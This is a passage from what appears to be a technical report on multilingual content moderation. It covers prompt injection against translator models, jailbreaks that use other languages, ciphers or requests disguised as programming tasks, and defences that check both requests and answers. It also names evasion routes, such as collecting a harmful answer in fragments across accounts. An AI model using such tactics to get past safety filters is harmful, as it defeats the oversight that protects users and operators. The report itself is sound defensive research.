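A rate of 100% means the conflicting instruction did no damage. On the translation task, six representative models averaged between 42% and 50%, depending on the language of the lower-ranking instruction.

GPT-5 did far better than the others, with a rate above 95% in every language when averaged over translation and three other kinds of task. If it did that well on translation, the other five models must have averaged only about 36%. The problem may be largely solved in the strongest models, at least for plain conflicts that nobody had tuned against them. But an operator who has to translate every message has a good reason to choose a cheaper model.

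In February 2026, Android Authority reported this problem in Google Translate, which sometimes followed instructions in the text instead of translating them. It happened only for certain languages, and users could avoid it by switching to the Classic mode. The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words* attributes the behaviour to Google's move to its Gemini language models in late 2025. The reports show that a provider can replace a dedicated translator with a language model while its customers keep using the same product. They cover only the consumer product, so they don't establish whether Google's translation service for businesses had the same fault.

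### What the guard would receive

None of these tests had a guard after the translator, so their consequences for moderation are a matter of inference.

In the side-branch arrangement, a translator that follows instructions in the message gives the guard the wrong text, while the target model still receives the original. If the translator summarises the message, the summary may leave out the harmful detail. If it returns nothing, the result depends on whether the pipeline fails open or closed. If it answers the message instead of translating it, the guard judges the answer. This can help the operator, because a harmful answer may be easier to flag than a harmful question. A harmless answer or a polite refusal to translate would probably pass.

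The formula for the risk gives a sense of scale. In the invented language that both components handle well, attacks succeed 7.5% of the time before counting refusals. Suppose an injection diverts the translator in 40% of attempts, which is the rise that the judge measured for general models under the direct format. If the guard flags only 5% of the diverted outputs, as it does with garbled text, the success rate becomes

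0.98 × (0.6 × 0.077 + 0.4 × 0.95) = 0.42

If the diversion rate is 7%, which is the rise for online systems, the result is about 14%. Both figures are probably too high, because the target model also receives the injected instruction and may follow it instead of answering the harmful request.

The in-line arrangement is safer in this respect because the original request never reaches the target model. But the gardener would get a confusing reply, since the target model would be responding to advice about mulch.

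### Instructions that survive translation

A translator that works perfectly creates a different risk, because it passes the injected instruction to the guard in good English.

A compact classifier, like most of those in Bell and colleagues' pipelines, always returns a score, although adding an instruction to the text could still change that score. If the guard is a language model, like X-Guard's, an instruction in the text could in principle change its label or make it write something other than a label.

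The closest evidence comes from another IHEval task, in which models had to identify the language of a passage that began with a request to summarise it. Without that request, each of the five models below identified the language at least 99.6% of the time. With it, GPT-4o still scored 99.7% and Qwen-2 72B 99.5%, but GPT-4o mini fell to 41.1%, Claude 3 Sonnet to 9.8% and Llama 3.1 70B to 6.2%.

Resistance on one task did not reliably predict resistance on another. GPT-3.5 Turbo kept a higher translation score than GPT-4o under conflict (57.7 against 38.3), but identified the language only 2.3% of the time. An operator who plans to use one model as both translator and guard would therefore have to test it in each role.

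Translating into English may also make the guard's job slightly harder. Moon and colleagues put a higher-ranking instruction in an English system message and a conflicting one in a user message. Models complied with the system message 45.9% of the time when the user message was also in English, and 49.2% on average when it was in one of the other five languages. A difference in language may help a model keep the two instructions apart, and translating into English removes that difference. The effect is small and was measured in general models. A guard trained only to give safety verdicts may be harder to divert, as the translation-tuned models were, but this evidence doesn't settle that.

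### Keeping the translator on task

The most direct defence is to use a dedicated translator, which removes the instruction channel. An operator using a commercial service needs to know what system it runs and to test it again after updates. A dedicated translator does not protect a guard that is a language model, because it should translate the injected instruction into English and pass it on. It may also be worse than a large general model at working out slang or mixed languages from context.

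An operator who prefers a general model can put the instruction to translate in the system message and label the user's text as material to translate. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes a further step, telling the model explicitly to rank the system message above everything else. These measures still depend on the model's learned behavior. In Moon and colleagues' tests, conflicts between the system message and the user's message were the hardest kind, with average compliance of 45% over all tasks.

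Developers can strengthen the habit with more training. The training in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) uses pairs of system and user messages, the format an operator would normally use for a translator. But a high average compliance rate offers limited protection against an attacker who keeps rewording an instruction.

The operator can also check whether each output really is a translation. BLEU is no use for this, because it compares the output with a correct translation, which the operator doesn't have. Some checks need only the original and the output:

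- **Form.** A question should normally still be a question after translation. This check is nearly free, but it doesn't work for messages that aren't questions, and an answer can end in a question mark too.
- **Language.** A language identifier can catch output that isn't in English. It can't catch an answer written in English, which is the failure that matters most here.
- **A model as judge.** A language model can compare the two texts. The judge in *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026), for example, has to flag output that is "not a translation at all".
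- **Questions about the content.** In *Do LLMs Understand Your Translations?* (2025), a language model writes questions and answers based on the original, which can then serve to test whether the translation preserves the same facts. This could catch a translation that leaves out one harmful clause, provided that one of the questions covers that clause.

The last two checks are the most informative, but both give the user's text to another language model, so an injected instruction could divert them too. Translating the output back and comparing it with the original can miss softened insults, as Ge and colleagues' Tamil results showed.

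How well failing closed works depends on how accurate the check is. In the WMT test, the judge rejected 8% of the general models' outputs and 9% of the online systems' outputs when there was no injection. A check with the same rejection rate in a chatbot that receives 10,000 non-English messages a day would hold back 800 to 900 of them, nearly all from honest users. Some of those rejections would be correct, since translators also fail on ordinary text. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B failed to translate some very short posts, such as a lone hashtag or username. The operator could send rejected messages to a dedicated translator and hold back only those that fail the check again.

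## Does checking the model's answers catch what the input check missed?

A harmful request that gets past the input check still has to produce a harmful answer, and the operator can check that answer before the user receives it. If the second check flags a share a of the harmful answers that reach it, the attack's success rate becomes

P(success with both checks) = P(success) × (1 − a)

In the invented language that the model handles much better than the translator, attacks succeeded 40% of the time before counting refusals. An output check that flags 80% of the resulting answers would lower this to 8%. But if the answers are in another language, the share it flags also depends on the back-translation.

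### Why an answer can be easier to judge

A request can be short, vague or disguised, but a useful answer has to be specific. If the translator turns the gardener's "malas hierbas" into "bad herbs", the English question is misleading. But an answer that recommends mulch, a hoe and pulling the plants up before they set seed is clearly about weeds, even if the translator still calls them "bad herbs".

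The length of an answer also helps the check, as it may have in X-Guard's test on model responses. If the translator garbles each mention of the harmful subject half the time, it garbles all five mentions in an answer only (1/2)⁵ ≈ 3% of the time. This estimate is optimistic because a translator that gets a term wrong once will often get it wrong throughout.

Some harm also appears only in the answer, where no input check could catch it. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) gives the example of an innocent question about pesticide toxicity whose answer drifts, several paragraphs in, towards how to make the substance.

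Even so, guards don't generally score higher on answers. In the comparison by Lenin and colleagues, WildGuard averaged an F1 of 85.8 on English prompts and 81.4 on English answers, while Llama Guard 3 scored 79.4 and 70.5. The prompts and answers came from partly different benchmarks, so the size of the gap means little. But answers pose their own difficulty because the guard has to judge how much practical help each one gives. A history of chemical weapons uses much the same words as instructions for making them.

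### Two filters on the same attack

In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested input and output checks together. They ran ten jailbreaks against seven models, using 417 harmful requests, and passed the results through six filters, five of which checked both the request and the answer. They conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly all the jailbreaks.

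The requests came from five English benchmarks, so the result doesn't cover other languages or translation. Being flagged by at least one of the six filters is also an easy standard to meet, because one of them, PromptGuard, flagged every harmless request in a separate test. The results for OpenAI's o3 model are better evidence, because it let through under 5% of harmful requests in most of the tests and flagged 14% of the harmless ones.

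The most relevant result concerns an attack that disguises the request as a programming task. The input filter has trouble reading such a request, much as an English guard has trouble with a bad translation. These are the results for two filters:

| Target model and filter | Requests flagged | Answers flagged | Passed both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's moderation service | 1% | 53% | 47% |
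| GPT-4 Turbo, Llama Guard | 39% | 77% | 21% |
| GPT-4o, OpenAI's moderation service | 10% | 59% | 41% |
| GPT-4o, Llama Guard | 39% | 85% | 13% |

The output check caught far more than the input check in all four cases. The last column overstates the danger because it includes answers that weren't harmful. Without any filter, the attack on GPT-4o succeeded 71% of the time and failed 29%. Since 41% of attempts passed both of OpenAI's checks, at least 12% of attempts must have been successful attacks that passed both.

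The two checks also tended to miss the same cases. Llama Guard missed 61% of the requests to GPT-4o and 15% of the answers. If the misses had been independent, 9% of cases would have passed both checks, but 13% did.

The output check did worse than the input check against another attack, which builds up to the harmful request over several messages. Llama Guard flagged 95% of these attacks on GPT-4o at the input stage but only 11% of the answers, although 43% of the attacks succeeded. The output check therefore missed at least about three quarters of the harmful answers.

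### A guard that judges the question instead

An output guard usually receives the question along with the answer, because whether "Sure, here is the recipe" is harmless depends on what was asked. In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) trained simple classifiers to recognise unsafe answers and tried adding several kinds of information, such as the answer's emotional tone. Only the question improved the results significantly for every type of classifier.

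The guard may learn to label answers based on the question alone. Lenin and colleagues tested for this with pairs of answers to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe. Their first guard labelled both answers correctly in only 13.9% of pairs, compared with 25% for random guessing. This happened because only 2.2% of the unsafe answers in its training data began with any safe text, so the guard could do well without processing much of the answer.

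This shortcut would be especially damaging in a translate-then-moderate pipeline. If the output guard bases its verdict on the same bad translation of the question that the input guard passed, it will repeat the input guard's mistake.

Lenin and colleagues corrected their guard with about 106,000 more answers, including many matched pairs, and then averaged the old and new versions. Its F1 on six English benchmarks rose from 72.8 to 83.6, with 38% fewer false positives. An operator can run the same paired test with translated answers on any output guard.

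### Asking for the answer in another language

In the side-branch arrangement, the output check constantly has to handle other languages, because models normally reply in the user's language. The two models tested in *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) did so for at least 94.6% of safety prompts in every language.

In the in-line arrangement, the guard can usually check an English answer. But a user can ask for the answer in another language, a different script, a mixture of languages or a cipher, and a good translator will pass that instruction on. The translation problem then moves from the input to the output. A language identifier can mislabel a mixed answer, a translator can fail on romanised text, and a guard can receive a cipher it can't decode.

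An operator that checks answers before delivering them could block any that aren't in English. This would stop the evasion if the language identifier were reliable, but it would also block harmless answers, such as a birthday greeting in Welsh.

The language of the answer also affects whether the target model refuses. Nawal and colleagues kept the harmful request in English, translated the web page that the model fetched, and told the model to answer either in English or in the page's language. In the four commercial models, the share of harmful answers rose from 50.3% when the models answered in English to 57.4% when they answered in the page's language. Of the answers that became harmful, 52% had been refusals in English.

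Nearly all of the increase came from the two higher-resource languages, where it was 12.3 percentage points. In the two lower-resource languages it was 1.4 points, within the margin of error. Harm therefore rose most in languages that translators tend to handle well, which helps an operator who back-translates.

A guard that takes the answer untranslated may have more trouble. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) reports that WildGuard's F1 on the answers in PolyGuard's test set falls from 74.5 in English to 44.4 in Arabic. But one version of Qwen3Guard scored 79.3 in English and 78.6 in Arabic.

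### Judging an answer by its translation

No published study appears to test a back-translating output check on its own against attacks. The closest evidence comes from researchers who used translation to check their own scoring.

Nawal and colleagues had GPT-4o label answers as harmful or harmless, first in the original language and then in English translation. In the lower-resource languages, the two labels agreed for 72.4% to 94.7% of answers, depending on the language and experiment. When they added a second translation system for two of the languages, all three labels agreed for only 60.3% to 85.5% of answers. An operator's choice of translator would therefore change many individual verdicts.

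Translation may not explain all of this disagreement. Gemini 3.1 Pro, used as a second judge, agreed with GPT-4o on 72.7% to 86.4% of answers, so many answers may have been borderline. Translation also had little effect on the overall rate, as GPT-4o judged 57.4% of answers harmful in the page's language and 56.3% harmful in English translation.

Atil and colleagues tested models in ten languages and had GPT-4o judge the answers without translating them, because this was more accurate in preliminary experiments. That is a reason to use a multilingual judge where one is available, but it doesn't help an operator whose guard handles only English.

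Their own classifiers, which also took untranslated answers, had an F1 of up to 0.89 on answers to jailbreak prompts but only 0.68 on other models' answers to plain harmful requests. The gap is probably due mostly to the makeup of the test. Models refused most of the plain requests, and when few answers are unsafe, even a modest number of false positives lowers the F1.

Technical answers may be the hardest to judge from a translation. According to *SingGuard* (2026), which presents a guard for text and images, a guard that moderates answers must recognise specialist jargon as well as harmful help. Spanish gardeners who graft fruit trees put "la púa" (the scion) into "el patrón" (the rootstock). A careless translator could turn this into putting the spike into the boss. The English text given to the guard would then lack both terms that identify the subject, though a Spanish gardener could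 easily follow the original.

Translation usually leaves chemical formulas, quantities and computer code unchanged. If an answer consists mostly of these, the guard receives much the same text whatever language the model answered in.

### The attacker needs a translator too

Back-translating the model's answer should arguably work better than translating the request. An attacker who doesn't speak the language of the answer has to translate it to use it. If they use a public translation service, the operator can use the same one, so any translation clear enough to help the attacker should also be clear enough for the guard to check.

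The 2023 test of GPT-4 by Yong and colleagues fits this argument. Their annotators judged English translations of the answers, so every answer they counted as a success was harmful in a translation that an operator could also have obtained. However, the method partly explains this result, because an answer that lost its harmful meaning in translation could not have counted as a success.

An invented example shows how much the argument depends on the attacker and the guard having the same translation. Suppose the attacker's translator usably translates 80% of the harmful answers, and the guard flags 90% of faithful translations and 5% of garbled ones.

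| Situation | Usable answers that get past the guard |
|---|---|
| The operator has the same translation as the attacker | 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% |
| The operator's translator garbles 40% of the answers that the attacker can use | 0.8 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.05) = 35% |
| The attacker speaks the language, and the operator's translator garbles 40% | 1 − 0.6 × 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.05 = 44% |

The last row is the most serious problem for the argument. An attacker who speaks the language doesn't need a translator, so the operator gains nothing from the attacker's choice of tools. The same is true when the attacker wants text for other people to read in that language, such as a threatening letter in Spanish.

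The second row is also realistic. The operator has to translate every answer quickly and cheaply, while the attacker has only a few to translate and has time to compare several translators or pay a person. The attacker also knows what they asked for, which makes it much easier to guess that "the spike" is a scion.

The argument fails again if the attacker collects the answer in fragments. Each fragment might look harmless in English, and the attacker can put them together before translating. The operator can respond by checking the whole conversation, but this doesn't work if the fragments come through different accounts.

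So the argument holds mainly for an attacker who speaks only English and uses ordinary tools. An output check might do better in tests with machine-translated requests than against a fluent speaker.

### How good are the answers?

An attacker also loses something if the model answers badly. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss without having to judge whether dangerous instructions were correct. They made models refuse harmless questions, such as maths problems, and then used eight jailbreaks to get answers. Since each problem has a known solution, they could count the mistakes:

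jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / normal accuracy

The accuracy after the jailbreak covers only the questions the model answered. A tax of 0 means the answers are as accurate as usual, and a tax of 1 means they are all wrong.

One of the eight jailbreaks translated the question into another language. It reduced Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on the hardest maths problems by more than 40%, from 44.5% to at most about 27%. Reductions from the other attacks ranged from almost none to 92%, and the attacks that succeeded most often did not consistently reduce accuracy the least. A larger model, with 405 billion parameters, did not lose less accuracy overall.

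The experiment translated the questions, so part of the loss may come from misunderstanding them rather than from writing in a weaker language. None of the eight attacks used a cipher, so we can only infer the loss from answering in one. If a model gets each letter of a cipher right 99% of the time, it will get a six-letter word right about 94% of the time (0.99⁶). A person can often repair a misspelled word but can't tell that a quantity is wrong.

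Weak models may be unable to write a useful answer. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), a model reproduced English song lyrics on request but couldn't do so in Yoruba because it couldn't write fluent Yoruba lyrics. In Nawal and colleagues' audit of small models, 79.2% of harmless answers cited language difficulties or were unusable when the models had to reply in a lower-resource language, compared with 51.5% in the higher-resource languages.

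Commercial models did much better in the same test. At most 11.7% of their harmless answers in any language were unusable, and most were refusals. The protection that unusable answers provide shrinks as models improve, as does the safety that comes from poor comprehension. Even instructions with some mistakes can be dangerous.

### A different defence with the same name

"Backtranslation" has another meaning in research on jailbreaks. In *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024), the term refers to working backwards from an answer to the question, and no change of language is involved. The defence has four steps:

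1. The target model answers the user's prompt, but the system holds the answer back.
2. A second language model reads only the answer and guesses what request could have produced it.
3. The target model receives the guessed request.
4. If the target model refuses it, the system refuses the original prompt too. Otherwise, the user gets the first answer.

The guessed request should state the harmful purpose without the attacker's disguise, because attackers have less control over the answer than over the prompt. The system ignores any guessed request that would be unlikely to produce the answer, so that a bad guess doesn't block a harmless prompt.

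Wang and colleagues tested this on 50 harmful requests and three models that are now old. The table shows how often each defence stopped an attack that an automated attacker had tuned against the defended system:

| Model | No defence | Model rates its own answer | Backtranslation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36% | 46% | 76% |
| Llama 2 13B | 64% | 68% | 94% |
| Vicuna 13B | 8% | 6% | 56% |

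The improvement is large, but the scoring was lenient. An attack counted as stopped unless a GPT-4 judge gave the answer the maximum harmfulness rating of 10. The defence was also weaker against this attacker than against one who had tuned the attack on the undefended model, whose attacks it stopped 88%, 98% and 94% of the time.

The two meanings could be combined. If the second model always wrote its guess at the request in English, whatever the language of the answer, the target model would judge the request in the language where it usually refuses most reliably. Wang and colleagues didn't test this, and it would still fail if the second model misunderstood the answer.

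### Checking an answer while the model writes it

Most chatbots stream their answers, displaying the text as the model produces it. A guard that checks only the finished answer may flag it after the user has already read the harmful part. Holding the whole answer back until the check is done avoids this but makes the user wait.

A streaming guard scores the answer after every token instead. The one built by Lenin and colleagues stops the answer if a single token scores at least 0.975 or two in a row score at least 0.70. When monitoring 64 answers at once, it takes 0.37 milliseconds per token for each answer. Unlike an ordinary guard, it can err by stopping an answer that would have turned out harmless or by stopping a harmful one too late.

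Back-translation makes streaming harder because languages put their words in different orders. A German sentence that begins "Ich habe die Rosen gestern" (I ... the roses yesterday) could end with "gegossen" (watered) or "ausgegraben" (dug up). A translator can't supply the English verb until the last word arrives, so a guard that scores English word by word can't score the sentence reliably before then.

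The practical solution is to hold back one sentence at a time. If a model writes 50 tokens a second and a sentence has 25, the user waits half a second for the first sentence, plus the time to translate and check it. After that, the system can check each sentence while the model writes the next one, and the user may not notice the delay.

However, a sentence translated by itself loses the context that made the answer easier to judge than the request. Retranslating everything so far restores the context but takes more work. For an answer of n sentences, the translator has to process

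1 + 2 + ... + n = n(n + 1)/2

sentences, which is 210 for an answer of 20. A cheaper compromise is to translate each sentence once, with the previous few as context, and let the guard read all the English so far.

Xin and colleagues found that checking both a request and its answer took 0.03 seconds with Llama Guard, 0.46 seconds with OpenAI's moderation service and 7.2 seconds with o3, not including translation. The strongest of these filters, o3, would therefore be too slow to check a streamed answer sentence by sentence, but an operator could use it afterwards to review conversations and suspend accounts.

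## How can the pipeline be repaired, and at what cost?

An operator can repair the input check without giving up the translator. Every repair places some burden on honest users, who send nearly all of the messages.

### The same text for every component

The translator, the guard and the target model can interpret the same message differently just because their software cleans it differently. To prevent this, the operator can normalise each message once, on arrival, and send the resulting canonical text to every component. The operator also has to switch off the components' own clean-up, which may not be possible with a commercial translation service.

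If the clean-up misses an invisible character inside a word, the translator and the target model still receive the same damaged word and differ only in how well they can process it.

The drawback of canonical text is that the target model also receives the alterations, so a bad one can cause a wrong answer as well as a wrong verdict. For example, NFKC turns a student's 10² into 102, and removing an invisible character can change a Persian word. When only the guard's copy is cleaned up, such errors can affect only the verdict.

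A gentler rule is to normalize all text to NFC and delete invisible characters only in scripts that don't need them. The operator can still make a second, more heavily cleaned copy for the guard and hold the message if the verdict changes. This requires another translation and guard run, but only for the few messages that the heavier cleaning alters.

### Can a program recognise a bad translation?

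The next repair adds a quality estimator after translation. This program scores a translation without needing a correct version for comparison. It's usually a multilingual language model that takes the original and the translation and returns a number. Developers train it on translations that people have rated.

One widely used estimator, COMET-Kiwi, gives scores from 0 to 1. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) used it to check 199 harmful prompts translated from English into five Indian languages, and the average score was 0.866. In a moderation pipeline, the operator would set a minimum score and send anything below it to another translator or to a guard that doesn't need a translation. If neither is available, the operator can hold the message or ask the user to rephrase it.

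A general quality score is a poor way to detect when a translation has lost a harmful meaning, because one wrong word in a fluent sentence may lower the score only slightly. Researchers treat such cases as a separate problem, critical error detection. *INVAR-Agri* (2026) describes critical errors as changes in meaning with health, safety, legal or financial consequences, such as a removed negation or a wrong number. It also cites an adversarial test in which a strong quality estimator failed to detect antonyms and removed negations.

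The usual measure for these detectors is the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of bad translations flagged and FN the number missed. TN is the number of good translations passed and FP the number flagged. A perfect detector scores 1 and a random one scores about 0.

Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2026), in *Towards Reliable Machine Translation*, compared detectors on three sets of English sentences translated into German:

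| Detector | WMT 2021 | WMT 2022 | Planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R-large, a compact model trained for the task | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o, with instructions only | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, with instructions only | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o mini, retrained on about 170,000 translations | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

Chopra and colleagues write that their retrained language models outperformed all the compact ones, but only GPT-4o mini did so on all three sets. The low scores in the first column matter most for moderation because the errors in that set are subtler and harder to find than those researchers plant on purpose. A softened threat or a misread slang word would be similarly subtle.

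GPT-4o mini's results on the WMT 2021 set would fit a detector that catches about 65% of the critical errors and wrongly flags about 15% of the good translations. Suppose an operator holds every message that such a detector flags. In the invented language that the target model handles much better than the translator, the attack's success rate before refusals falls from 40% to

0.8 × (0.5 × 0.05 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.35) = 0.15

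This is a big improvement, but if the translator also garbles half of the harmless messages, the operator holds 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 40% of those. In the language that both components handle well, the operator would hold 16.5% of harmless messages to lower the success rate from 7.5% to 5%.

Both calculations assume that the detector works equally well in every language, which is optimistic, since Chopra and colleagues tested only translation from English into German. In *Lost in the Source Language* (2024), older language models such as GPT-3.5 made both kinds of error. They found most of the critical errors in 50 bad translations, but they also reported many errors that weren't there and overlooked crucial information in the original more than a quarter of the time.

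A narrower check that compares only safety verdicts may suit moderation better. *CultureGuard* built training data by translating English texts into other languages and back, keeping only those whose safety label stayed the same. An operator has no English original, but could translate each message with two different systems and hold it if the guard's verdicts differ. Translation errors that don't affect safety would then rarely cause a message to be held. The check would miss a harmful request that both systems translate into something harmless.

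### Decoding before the guard

A quality estimator is little help with a cipher, because encoded text has no ordinary meaning for it to compare. The operator can instead try to decode such messages before the guard receives them. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *DecipherGuard*, built a system that does this in front of Llama Guard 3, in three steps:

1. Try to decode the message from a common byte encoding.
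2. If that fails, run a language identifier. If the message is in one particular low-resource language, translate it into English with Google Translate.
3. Otherwise, try every possible letter shift and keep the version that the identifier labels as English.

They also retrained Llama Guard on 940 jailbreak prompts, then tested the versions on other prompts made with the same ten attacks. They published the share of jailbreak prompts blocked and a combined score, from which the share of harmless prompts blocked follows:

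| System | Jailbreak prompts blocked | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.7% | about 0.1% |
| With decoding | 76.2% | about 0.1% |
| With retraining | 92.3% | about 0.9% |
| With both | 94.1% | about 1.1% |

Decoding did well for a step that requires no training, but it added less than two points once the guard had been retrained. This may be because the guard learned to flag encoded text whatever it contains, since every retraining example was labelled unsafe. The harmless test prompts were ordinary instructions, so the test doesn't measure how often a programmer who pastes in encoded data would be blocked.

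The full system flagged 99% of the byte-encoded prompts, up from 3% for Llama Guard alone, and 85% of the shifted ones, up from 5%. In the low-resource language, the rate rose from 33% to 76%. Llama Guard flagged 82% of the same requests in plain English, so even with retraining, detection in the low-resource language remained six percentage points lower.

This design is incomplete as a general pipeline. It translates only one language, so an ordinary question in Spanish would go to the step that detects shifted letters. An attacker can also choose an encoding that the decoder doesn't cover. Yang and colleagues tested the design only against fixed attacks, not against an attacker who adapts to it.

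A guard can score much lower on new attacks than on public prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten open guards on English prompts. The most accurate, Qwen3Guard, correctly classified 91% of prompts from public collections but only 34% of 145 new ones. Young suspects that the guard had trained on the public prompts. But nearly all the new prompts were harmful, and Young designed them to be subtle, so some of the drop probably reflects their difficulty.

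The decoder added a median of 38 milliseconds to the 333 that the guard took, and it spent almost all of that added time trying letter shifts. The 38 milliseconds include little translation time because most of the test prompts were never sent to Google Translate, so a user whose message needs translating would wait longer.

The operator also has to decide whether to send the decoded text to the target model. Doing so ensures that the moderator and the target model receive the same text. But if a student asked what a line of hexadecimal says, the model would receive the line already decoded and give a confused reply.

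### Judging the original and the translation together

A translation can lose a harmful meaning that is clear in the original, so the operator can have one guard classify the original and another classify the translation, and block the message if either flags it. Suppose that each guard misses 20% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones:

| | Errors independent | Errors on the same inputs |
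|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests missed by both | 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% | 20% |
| Harmless messages flagged by at least one | 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% | 5% |

If both guards miss the same requests but flag different harmless messages, the operator nearly doubles the false positives and catches nothing extra. For cases in between, let p be each guard's miss rate and ρ the correlation between their misses:

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

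With p = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, the guards miss 12% together, three times the figure for independent guards.

A second guard can add little in absolute terms even when the two guards' errors are independent. Among 10,000 non-English messages a day, ten of them harmful, it would catch 1.6 more harmful messages on average and block about 475 more harmless ones, or about 300 for each extra catch. Real guards can have higher false positive rates than the 5% assumed here. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), Llama Guard 3 caught 85% of a curated set of violations but also blocked 9% of harmless inputs. Two independent guards with that rate would together block 17% of harmless inputs.

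*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they had different developers and architectures.

This measure doesn't transfer directly to guards, because a safe-or-unsafe verdict can be wrong in only one way. Young's results are more relevant. On 291 of the 1,445 prompts, at least seven of the ten guards failed. If the guards' errors had been independent, given each guard's accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts, there would have been only about 140 such prompts. Some of the failures were outputs with no usable verdict.

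Taking a majority vote among more models would keep false positives down, but it can't correct a mistake that most of them make. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A pipeline can use that wider coverage by blocking a message whenever any guard flags it, but it then also blocks every harmless message that any guard flags by mistake.

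A guard that receives the original text and one that receives the translation should share fewer errors than two guards that receive the same text. If the translator garbles a slang word, the guard on the original may still recognise it. But a request disguised as a programming task may get past both guards, since the disguise survives translation. Nobody appears to have measured how often two such guards miss the same requests. The guard on the original may also be less accurate in some languages than in others. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* cites SEAHateCheck, an evaluation that found the lowest accuracy in Tagalog.

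Guards with different training are therefore better than two versions of one model. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) makes a similar point about robots, where a guard that overlaps with the model it monitors can fail along with it. In a side-branch arrangement, however, it helps if the translator fails on the same texts as the target model, because a request that the target model can't understand does no harm.

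### Sending the translation to the target model

In the in-line arrangement, the target model never receives the original, so a harmful request succeeds only if its meaning survives translation and the guard then misses it. If t is the chance that the translation keeps the harmful sense and d is the guard's detection rate on faithful translations,

P(success) = t(1 − d)

This assumes that the target model always understands the English and never refuses. With d = 0.95, the three invented languages compare as follows:

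| Language | t | Side-branch | In-line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both components handle it well | 0.97 | 7.5% | 4.9% |
| The model handles it much better than the translator | 0.50 | 40% | 2.5% |
| Neither component handles it well | 0.10 | 13% | 0.5% |

The improvement is largest where the side-branch arrangement is weakest. Real attack success rates may be lower still, since models tend to refuse more reliably in English. The target model would also normally answer in English, which made harmful answers less common in the commercial models that Nawal and colleagues tested. When they had GPT-5.5 rejudge the same answers, answering in English still lowered the share of harmful answers, from 54.1% to 48.7%.

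An attacker can still look for a request that translates faithfully and gets past the English guard. That request could succeed close to 100% of the time, whatever the average success rate across requests. The in-line arrangement is therefore an improvement, but it still leaves the operator with much the same problem as running an English-only chatbot.

This repair also affects honest users, whose messages go through the same translator. If it preserves harmless meanings as often as harmful ones, 3% of honest users in the first language get an answer to a garbled question, as do half in the second and 90% in the third. Attacks succeed only 0.5% of the time in the third language, mainly because the service barely works there.

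In this arrangement, harmful meanings lost in translation are no longer dangerous, so a quality estimator instead protects honest users from bad answers. The operator could also show users the English translation and let them correct it, but this would help an attacker who wants to copy or test the translator.

### What translation does to the answers

Most measurements of this trade-off come from older models. Yung, Dolatabadi and colleagues tested a more drastic version of the idea in *Round Trip Translation Defence against Large Language Model Jailbreaking Attacks* (2024). They translated English jailbreak prompts through three languages unrelated to English and back into English before the target model received them. Against Vicuna, a small open model, the attack success rate fell from 98% to 26%. With only one intermediate language, it fell to 52%. The translated prompts contained nearly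 20% fewer uncommon words, and the researchers think this plainer wording made the harmful purpose easier for the model to detect.

The 26% figure is probably too low, because the attacker in that test could not adapt to the translation. Wang and colleagues tested their own defence, which infers the request from the answer, against an attacker who targeted the whole defended system. But they did not run this kind of adaptive test with attacks that use the model's output probabilities.

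The round trip also reduced the number of school maths problems GPT-4 solved, from 435 of 500 to 357. Losing 18% of the correct answers would be a serious drawback for a chatbot, though Yung and colleagues call the impact low. An in-line pipeline translates each question only once, so it should lose fewer correct answers where the translator is good.

For text that starts in another language, translation can also improve the answer. Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty (2025), in *Beyond English*, gave GPT-3.5 Turbo four kinds of task in the original language, in English translation, and in mixtures of the two. Their results show how often translating the whole prompt beat leaving it alone:

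| Task | Languages where full translation did better |
|---|---|
| Summarising an article | 10 of 10 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 9 of 11 |
| Finding names in a text | 3 of 11 |
| Answering a question from a passage | 1 of 11 |

The last two tasks require the model to copy words from the text. After full translation, the copied words had to be translated back before they could match the answer key. Google Translate handles Russian well, so this second translation probably explains why the Russian question-answering score fell from about 0.65 to 0.17. A user who asks for an exact quotation from a contract would have the same problem.

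The best results usually came from translating some parts of the prompt and leaving others in the original language. In a moderation pipeline, leaving parts untranslated brings back the comprehension mismatch, because the target model again receives text that the English guard can't reliably classify.

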